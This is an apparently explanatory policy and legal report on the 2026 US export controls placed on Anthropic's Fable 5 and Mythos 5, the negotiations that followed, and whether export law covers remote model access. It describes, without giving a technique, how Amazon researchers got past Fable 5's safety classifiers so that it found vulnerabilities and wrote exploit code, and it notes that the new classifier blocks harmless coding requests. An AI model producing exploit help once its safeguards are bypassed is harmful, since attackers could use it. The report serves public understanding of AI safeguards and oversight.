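Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Commerce let him export the printed textbook chapter that contained such code but said he would need a license for an electronic version. A district judge ruled against him in July 1998, finding source code too functional to count as protected expression. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000). It held that the First Amendment protects source code but that national security can outweigh the protection,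 and it left the lower court to apply this to the new rules. This is the only appeals court ruling on free speech from the three cases that still stands. None of the cases settles whether a model's weights are speech, and Vagle (2026) considers that question unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

### Where the comparison with AI models holds

Frontier labs want foreign customers as much as software companies did in the 1990s, and in both cases the government used that to try to get companies to do things no law required. The export limits also affected Americans both times. The June shutdown affected them because Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026).

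The comparison between AI and encryption is weaker for enforcement. PGP spread despite the controls because anyone with a copy could pass it on, even in a book. A frontier lab that obeys an order can cut off its customers' access at once. Models with published weights are more like PGP. To control them, BIS would have to override the exemption for published material, as the 1996 rule did for encryption code in electronic form.

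Foreign customers who could not buy American encryption had hundreds of alternatives. Only a few companies make frontier models, so losing access to one matters more. That advantage lasts only while competitors stay behind. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* argues that the June restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere.

Anthropic also has a stronger reason to do what it agreed to than the companies did in 1996. They got permission to export before doing the work they owed in return, whereas in June the government cut off access and restored it after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

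Finally, the 1996 bargain was a published rule. Any company could read what it had to promise, and its American competitors faced the same terms. The encryption rules gave the whole industry the same grievance, and the industry took it to Congress together. The June letter was private, so other labs could not learn from it what would keep them out of trouble. They also had less reason to object, because a lab may gain customers when a competitor receives such a letter.

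## What happened when the US put export controls on Anthropic's models?

Bloomberg published the June letter to Anthropic on the 16th, four days after the company received it, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Other labs could then read what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had ordered, though he had given no reasons for it. Officials and people close to Anthropic also described the episode to reporters, mostly on condition of anonymity. They agree on the order of events and most of the times, but disagree about how dangerous the flaw in the model was and whether Anthropic refused to deal with it.

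### Tension before the launch

In April Anthropic had released its first Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Only selected organizations could use it, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their own software before attackers found the same weaknesses. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the program began with 12 partners and soon added about 40 more American companies. Anthropic later sent the government a list of 111 other organizations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. Then the company told officials that it had added about 50 more.

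One of the 50 was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Some reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over this customer a couple of weeks before the June letter, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company cut the customer off without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released its next models. Officials were therefore considering controls before anyone reported a jailbreak, which helps explain how they could act so quickly after the report.

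### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests and answers.

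A source close to Anthropic said that the company had notified officials of the release in advance several times and that they did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Cai and Haslett report that the administration and Britain's AI Security Institute had both reviewed the model.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Bessent, which he did the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy told Bessent he was worried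 about the cyber abilities of every lab's best models. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that they started differently, with the administration asking Amazon for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

After senior officials met on Friday morning, they tried to reach Amodei. Officials told Politico they had heard he was at a wellness retreat, a claim Anthropic called "absolutely false." A person close to the company said that officials first asked for him around noon, that Anthropic offered them other senior leaders in the meantime, and that he was on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

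Amodei joined three calls with about half a dozen officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision." The officials decided to cut off access, and Trump approved, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

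Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its central order, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for a license before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "'foreign person' wherever located." According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, this covered sending a model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. Anthropic could apply through BIS's ordinary online portal.

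Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He cited rules meant to keep technology from foreign military intelligence rather than the old control-list entry for model weights, and lawyers soon questioned this legal basis.

The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time. To keep the models on for Americans, it would have had to guess who was American, and each wrong guess could have been a violation. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was disabling both models for all customers. Both were offline by about 10 pm. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

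Kessler, the head of BIS, had joined some of Friday's calls. In July he told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials from several agencies had discussed the model, but no formal process had required them to put their evidence in writing or to consider a narrower order.

### Michael's two hours

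Michael said the controls came within two hours of Anthropic's refusal. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, so by his account Anthropic refused after about 3:20 pm. According to the Anthropic source, the government first demanded the shutdown at 1 pm, and the 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 pm. Anthropic could still have refused later, because Cai and Haslett write that the administration imposed the controls shortly after a call with Amodei.

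Officials appear to have spent less than the 24 hours they described to Politico trying to persuade Anthropic. That period runs from Jassy's warning on Thursday to the letter on Friday evening, and for much of it officials were talking to Amazon, other companies and one another. If they first asked for Amodei around noon on Friday, they spent at most about five hours trying to persuade him. One official told Axios that the talks with Anthropic took up hours "early Friday," which might mean they began sooner, but the Axios report gives no times for them.

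News reports also differ about when the 90-minute deadline was set. The Decoder says Anthropic had 90 minutes from the letter to comply with it, and the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) also describes the 90 minutes as time to comply. People close to Anthropic told Axios and Politico that the deadline came in the government's demand earlier that day. Their version is more likely, because the order took effect immediately and so left no grace period.

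A senior White House official told Politico in June that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours." Officials seem to have wanted the government to look patient then, whereas Michael wanted it to look quick in October. The timeline partly supports both accounts, since the talks with Anthropic lasted hours but the worldwide shutdown came only about a day after Amazon's warning.

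### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case in a post on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past the guardrails that separate the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. Sacks thought it was hard to call a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon anything but serious.

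Anthropic's own claims about Mythos support his concern. The company says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. White House officials had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb, and they were baffled when he would not take the model down. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn (2026) quotes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, blamed the company's publicity, writing that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

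Anthropic did not deny that Amazon's technique worked, but argued that it gave users nothing dangerous. It explained that the classifiers block plainly harmful requests, such as one for a complete attack, and ambiguous requests, which could come from an attacker or a defender. As a safety margin, they also block some requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic had made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user who gets around the classifiers only within the margin receives help that was unlikely to be dangerous. A universal jailbreak would instead open up a whole class of harmful abilities. Anthropic said that testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding one.

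Anthropic tried the tasks in Amazon's report on other models to check whether the bypass had exposed abilities that other models lacked. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write code to exploit the one vulnerability.

These tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves, because anyone could already get them elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about what else the same technique might have unlocked with more attempts. Anthropic's first description was also incomplete. On 12 June it mentioned "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" but not that Fable 5 had written code to exploit one of them, which it included in its longer account on 30 June. An official who had read Amazon's report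 could reasonably have thought that Anthropic was playing the problem down.

The government's evidence is harder to judge. A White House official told Politico that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt that they had "proof," but did not explain what it proved. Anthropic agreed that the bypass worked. The government would have had a much stronger case if the NSA had found that the bypass gave people abilities they could not get from other public models, which would contradict Anthropic's tests. Lutnick's letter contained no such finding. The NSA may have had classified reasons for concern, though it had also been asking for controls before the bypass came to light.

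The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined Fable 5's original safeguards and the ones Anthropic added later. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both are "extraordinarily strong." Safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap, so this does not refute Amazon's finding. But the assessment is awkward for Commerce, which had restricted the model while it had the original safeguards.

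Outside security experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and once advised on an international export-control agreement, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She concluded that the researchers had obtained ordinary defensive help, the kind people need to find flaws, fix them and test the repairs. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes her calling the restrictions "heavy handed" and "misguided." In a post on her company's website, Moussouris asked the government to lift the controls and restore defenders' access.

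Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter making the same request. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Many of them wanted the models for their own work, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they also had experience with competing models from that work. They wrote that models of the Mythos class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "are not uniquely good." Their assessment helped Anthropic's case against the controls but contradicted its claim that Mythos 5 was better than every other model. If the signers were right, both the company and the government had exaggerated the capabilities behind Fable 5's safeguards.

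On the public evidence, Anthropic had the better argument about what Amazon found. Officials had reason to worry about what a more serious bypass could release, but they did not show that this one was nearly that serious.

The flaw also does not explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5. Only vetted partners could use that model, and they did not need a jailbreak, because Anthropic had deliberately given it fewer safeguards. The Semafor article *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) offers another possible reason. It cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the Fable jailbreak. The article relies on one anonymous source, but its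 explanation fits both the earlier dispute over the telecommunications company and a letter that cited military intelligence and covered both models.

### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that it imposed the controls "reluctantly" after he refused. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic initially took the position that this was not a real issue and that it would do nothing. Another person told Politico that the main problem was Anthropic's "lack of seriousness," and that the administration would never have imposed the controls if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

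People close to Anthropic dispute this. One told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue. Another told Politico that officials never begged the company or even asked it to work with them, and only announced a 90-minute deadline. The company also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Amazon had told it about the bypass, and by Friday night it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, but it had to infer from that report what officials were worried about.

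Both sides' accounts are consistent with Amodei declining to switch the model off that afternoon but being willing to work on the flaw. Officials would call that a refusal, because they thought the model was dangerous while it was online. Sacks's choice between a fix and a withdrawal was in practice a request for a withdrawal, because Anthropic could hardly have finished a fix by 2:30 pm. It spent part of the next two weeks building one with the government's help.

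Anthropic had some reason to be surprised by the demand. It says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release, and it had said publicly at the launch that no one could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. That is true, but officials who had reviewed the model beforehand could have known this too. They and Anthropic had not settled how bad a jailbreak had to be before the company should withdraw a model, or who would decide.

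### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, all senior technical staff, were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce Department officials the next day. Officials also planned meetings with the CIA and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on guardrails that no one could bypass. Many security experts say nobody knows how to build such guardrails for any AI model, so Anthropic could not have met the demand.

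The two sides then turned to more achievable goals, and Politico reported on 18 June that they were discussing how to restore access and a shared framework for judging which future jailbreaks were dangerous. Anthropic also changed its negotiator. Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials while Amodei took a "hands-off role," which reduced friction, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for an article carried by Fortune. Officials told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns.

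The US first eased the controls on Friday 26 June, in a second letter from Lutnick. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he dropped the license requirement for sharing Mythos 5 with the organizations on an attached list. Reddie (2026) adds that the exemption covered those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. According to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use Mythos 5 again.

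Fable 5 stayed restricted for another four days, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, even though the jailbreak had involved Fable 5. That order makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the models. They could check a list of a hundred organizations, but with Fable 5 they had to rely on the classifiers to stop a dangerous user. Limiting access to a list was also similar to what Anthropic had done in April, when it gave its first Mythos model only to selected partners.

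On Tuesday 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models after 18 days. He attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented by" the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion is the export-control term for goods or technology ending up with the wrong user. Fable 5 was back online worldwide on Wednesday 1 July.

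### The terms of release

Anthropic's main technical concession was a new classifier that detects the behavior described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to the less capable Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The 99% figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported, not to jailbreaks in general, and Anthropic still says that making any model immune to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

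The new classifier inconveniences users by blocking harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Security workers had already been joking about Fable 5's oversensitive safeguards on launch day. Anthropic had argued that the bypass gave people only routine defensive help. If so, it got its model back partly by making it less useful for that kind of work.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments Anthropic had made. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. These commitments are loosely worded, and the letter does not specify how quickly Anthropic must act on a risk, which activity it must report, or whether working on protocols means accepting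 the ones officials want. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms remain undisclosed.

Anthropic published more detailed promises of its own the same day. It promised to give the government early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its technical staff available to help with the tests. It also said it would quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the safeguards it builds in response. It promised to set aside computing power and staff for joint research, and to help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

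The company also began to address the missing agreement on how bad a jailbreak has to be. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it is drafting a way to score a jailbreak's severity on four criteria:

- how much it adds to what people can already do with other tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people can find or obtain the technique

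By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could produce the same results. A government that accepted the framework might find it harder to justify another shutdown over a similar flaw. The framework would also make it harder for Anthropic to dismiss a serious flaw, since the company has promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class.

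Lutnick kept the power to bring the controls back. In the letter, which Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) saw for Reuters, he reserved the right to reconsider "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments." Anthropic can control whether it keeps its commitments, but a change in circumstances could mean a new jailbreak, a new intelligence report or a change of mind in the White House. Spencer Fane points out that the letter gives no criteria for reimposing a license requirement and doesn't guarantee Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal.

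The government gained early access to future models and a promise of prompt reports, and it could reimpose the controls with another letter. Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had worked with federal agencies on testing before releases for nearly two years. But that cooperation had been voluntary, and Anthropic now risked losing its foreign customers if Lutnick decided that it had stopped cooperating. In return, the government gave up its reported demand for safeguards that no one could bypass. It also restored access to the model even though Anthropic still said publicly that the original flaw was minor.

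Anthropic regained its two best models a few weeks after filing confidentially to go public. It did not have to concede that officials had been right about the flaw, but it also did not get the open, legally grounded process it had asked for on the night of the shutdown. Although Lutnick had removed the license requirement for everyone, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when the rest of its American and foreign Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5 back.

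## Does the law allow export controls on access to an AI model?

The government has clear power over exports of unpublished model weights. Letting someone send a question to a model and get an answer back is much less clearly an export. BIS had told companies since 2009 that remote use of software on an American server was not an export. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the June letter to apply technology-transfer laws to the mere use of a model. No court appears to have decided whether the law allows this.

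Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports of any item subject to the EAR. BIS can do this if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia.

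Section 4817 applies to any country, but the government is supposed to identify the technologies through a set process first. Section 744.22 doesn't require that process but covers only a short list of countries. To control access to a model under either section, the government also has to show that using the model involves an export, a reexport (a shipment from one foreign country to another) or a transfer within a foreign country.

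### Is a model "technology"?

Whether a model counts as "technology" matters most for foreigners inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule covers only technology and source code. Design plans for a missile guidance system would clearly qualify as technology, because they are "necessary" for producing a particular item. A general-purpose model is harder to connect to a particular item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify one. The EAR's definition of technology mentions "models," but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, well before anyone sold AI models.

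The government has a better argument about weights. They are information, and nobody can run the model without them. BIS treated them as technology in the AI Diffusion Rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, and although the entry for weights is gone, section 744.22(b) applies to unlisted items too. Lutnick's letter named the models rather than their weights, which Mayer Brown considers a first for Commerce. The difference matters a great deal when a customer uses the model without receiving the weights, but hardly at all when a lab ships a copy abroad, since the weights go with it.

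In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) gives a broader version of the government's case, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good reason to think BIS has authority over models, but it does not establish what counts as exporting one.

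### The exception for published software

The Harvard Law Review essay on the June order suggests that the EAR's exception for published software gives Anthropic "a plausible out," since anyone could sign up for Fable 5. But Anthropic only let customers use the model, not download it or pass on copies, so it had not published the software itself.

This argument also conflicts with a better one, which is that a lab in Anthropic's position exported nothing. If customers never receive the model, Anthropic does not export it by serving them, but it does not publish it either.

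### Is using a model over the internet an export?

In January 2009, BIS advised that providing computing power through a cloud service is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that letting foreigners remotely use software hosted on an American server was not an export if they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown also cites an advisory opinion from 2011. All three opinions were still on BIS's website in June, and companies have widely relied on them.

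API access closely matches this description, since customers get only text back.

BIS's definition of a release supports the same conclusion. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. The deemed-export rule is also relevant because it exempts object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from object code to the source code.

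The government's best reply would be that access can transfer a model's capabilities even though the weights never move. This can happen through distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has often warned that foreign labs such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities in this way. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that access should not count as a release just because distillation is possible, since object code does not count as one just because it could be reverse engineered.

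That comparison understates the problem, since Anthropic says distillation has already happened. But even if distillation counts as a release, the recipient is the customer who collects the answers and trains a model on them. An engineer in Toronto who asks for help with a bug has not acquired the model's capabilities. Distillation is therefore a better reason to restrict suspicious bulk use than to cut off every foreign user.

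If access to the model is not an export, the June letter may not have prohibited it. Lutnick used existing legal terms for exports and transfers, and under BIS's earlier reading of those terms, Anthropic could have kept serving foreign customers without a license. But Anthropic could hardly have relied on that reading under threat of criminal penalties.

### Answers as exports

Rozenshtein's theory that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology avoids the problem of release, because customers do receive the answers. Since 2022 the EAR have included a control that could apply, which covers some technology for developing "intrusion software," a category that includes certain hacking tools. The control excludes cyber incident response and reporting vulnerabilities to the people responsible for fixing them, so it doesn't cover much ordinary security work. It would therefore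 be hard to apply to Amazon's findings if, as the security expert Katie Moussouris concluded, the researchers had obtained only routine defensive help.

Lutnick's letter did not visibly rely on this theory. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that he did not mention individual outputs or say which controlled items they might help someone build. Answers that a model has not yet written may also be only "potential access." Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argue that export law was designed for "discrete transfers of static information between known parties" and fits AI poorly. Mayer Brown allows for a narrower reading of the letter, in which BIS was targeting the models' offensive abilities and not claiming authority over AI models in general.

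The government needs more than dangerous answers to justify a ban on all foreign access. Rozenshtein writes that it would have to defend the ban as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. If controlled information can get past the safeguards unpredictably, only a complete cutoff is certain to keep it from foreigners. Export law allows for precaution, because section 744.22(b) requires only an unacceptable risk, not proof that a foreign army has obtained anything.

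The precautionary argument is stronger for Mythos 5, since its users could get advanced cyber help without a jailbreak. For Fable 5, the argument depends on how well its safeguards worked, and Anthropic reports that Commerce's testers thought they were extremely strong. Even a justified precaution could have been narrower; for example, BIS could have required Anthropic to obtain a license before providing specified kinds of cyberattack technology.

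### From a few countries to every foreign person

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in specific countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to foreign persons everywhere, including Canadians and Britons, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities give BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it calls a license requirement on these grounds, regardless of country or end use, "without precedent."

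The government could answer that a ban limited to users in China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese spy agency could use a front company in Singapore or borrow someone's account in London. BIS already reasons this way about chips. Its November 2026 rule requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because chips sent there might end up elsewhere.

But that rule is more selective than the June letter, which made no distinctions between countries or buyers. The letter even cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Section 744.22(b) also refers to "specific" exports, and a license requirement for sending a product to any foreigner anywhere is hard to call specific. The government would probably answer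 that the letter was specific because Lutnick named one company and two models.

### Did Commerce follow the statute's procedures?

Section 4817 would let Commerce avoid the limit on countries, but it requires the government to identify emerging technologies through an interagency process that includes a public comment period. The text suggests that this identification comes before Commerce sets controls. Commerce may set the controls by informing a person that a license is required, so Congress expected it to use letters for emerging technologies.

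In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent six days after the June letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had completed that process and, if not, what allowed it to go ahead. They also asked about the evidence of a military-intelligence risk, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and whether Commerce would use public rulemaking if it planned to apply such controls to other labs. Kessler's testimony that the order needed no interagency review suggests that Commerce had not put the two models through that process.

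The government's best defense is the word "interim", which it could read to mean that a letter can restrict a technology while the government decides whether to identify it formally. An emergency control would be of little use if officials had to finish a long public process first. Commerce could also point out that in 2018 BIS asked for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI. But that list had 14 broad categories, and asking for comments on AI in general falls far short of identifying two models as essential to national security.

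Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead define the technical features that concern it and publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list. BIS did this in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyze geospatial images. A published control would let every lab see whether its model was covered. The Cato Institute objected that nobody had expected the June restrictions, and that the government should have treated other labs' models with similar cyber capabilities the same way.

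### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS explicit power over remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that the bill would add remote access to the activities BIS can regulate under ECRA, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. BIS could then require licenses for remote access and penalize violations.

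The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The definition doesn't require anything to cross a border, so it would seem to cover both a Canadian in San Francisco who uses a model on a server in Oregon and a customer in Toronto. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the new power would apply only after a determination that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

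The bill's supporters have instead talked mostly about how Chinese companies barred from buying advanced American chips can rent them over the internet. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. If Congress passes a version limited to rented computing power, BIS may still lack clear authority over a customer who only sends prompts to a lab's model.

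The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. In late June, after the Anthropic letter, the advocacy group FDD Action was still promoting the bill in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) as a way to close a "dangerous loophole." The Senate does not appear to have voted on it since.

Critics of the June letter ask why the House would vote to grant a power that BIS already had. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS needed new authority. But in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the office of Senator McCormick, a sponsor, wrote only that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access, which could mean either that the power is missing or that the law is unclear. According to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), the House Select Committee on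 China described the bill as a clarification. Courts are also wary of using an unfinished bill to interpret a law that an earlier Congress passed. The bill supports the critics' view, but BIS's own opinions are stronger evidence for it.

### What the November chip rule adds

BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, attaches its license requirements to exports and transfers of chips, which ECRA already lets BIS regulate. The rule therefore doesn't show that BIS has found the missing power in existing law, although its title might suggest it has. BIS wrote in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that its aim was to align protections on remote access with the controls on physical shipments.

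The rule applies most broadly to chips that are already abroad. If a data center in Malaysia starts renting large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company, it may need a license even though the chips have not moved. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule treats this change in use as a transfer within the country. BIS already defined such transfers to include a change in an item's end use, so the rule extends its authority over exported goods. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

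The same method could work for a model if a lab sent a copy of its weights to London. BIS could make the license depend on who was allowed to use that copy. Licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China already include a similar condition, which prohibits unauthorized remote use by third parties. If the data center is in the United States, BIS has no exported item to attach such a condition to. Participants in a working group that Tang and Tran describe thought limits on overseas data centers were "quite doable" but saw harder legal questions about foreigners' remote use of hardware in the United States.

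The rule gives some support to the government's case for controlling access to models. Wiley writes that it narrows BIS's old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it, and Morrison Foerster says that BIS made "contestable" claims about the legality of some past remote access. BIS evidently holds its old opinions less firmly than it did. But if its existing powers plainly covered remote use, BIS could have regulated that use directly and would not have needed such an elaborate rule about chips.

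### What courts can review

People who object to a federal agency's decision usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows courts to overturn decisions that are arbitrary or made without following required procedures. ECRA exempts BIS from that act's provisions on judicial review and from its requirement to seek public comments. BIS regularly uses the comment exemption, as in its November 2026 rule *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*. Because of the review exemption, Anthropic probably could not have gotten the June letter overturned just by showing that the evidence was weak or that Lutnick had failed to explain his decision.

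Courts can still hear constitutional claims, as the judge did in Philip Karn's encryption case. A lab might argue that a model's answers are protected speech, though the encryption cases did not settle that question.

A company can also claim that an agency acted entirely outside its legal powers, but such claims rarely succeed. The Supreme Court compared them to a Hail Mary pass in a 2025 case about nuclear waste. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged Commerce's decision to add it to a list of companies facing export restrictions. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the company because it had not shown that Commerce plainly violated a clear and mandatory limit in ECRA.

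Under that standard, a lab could not win just by showing that Lutnick had departed from BIS's old opinions, because those opinions are not part of the statute. The lab would have to persuade a court that ECRA's power over exports clearly does not cover remote use. It could also argue that Commerce skipped the identification process, which is in the statute. But the government would respond that section 744.22 gave it a separate basis for the letter that did not require that process.

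A lab could instead ignore the letter and defend itself if the government prosecuted. Prosecutors would have to prove that the lab willfully violated export law, and BIS's published opinions would be useful evidence for the defense. But the executives would risk prison on an unsettled legal question.

Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warned in June against assuming that judges would reject the government's position, because courts give the government considerable leeway on national security. It noted that some lawyers had been too quick to predict that the Pentagon's supply chain label on Anthropic would be defeated. A judge later found the label unlawful, but that took about six months, far longer than the June controls lasted.

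### Legion LegalTech v. United States

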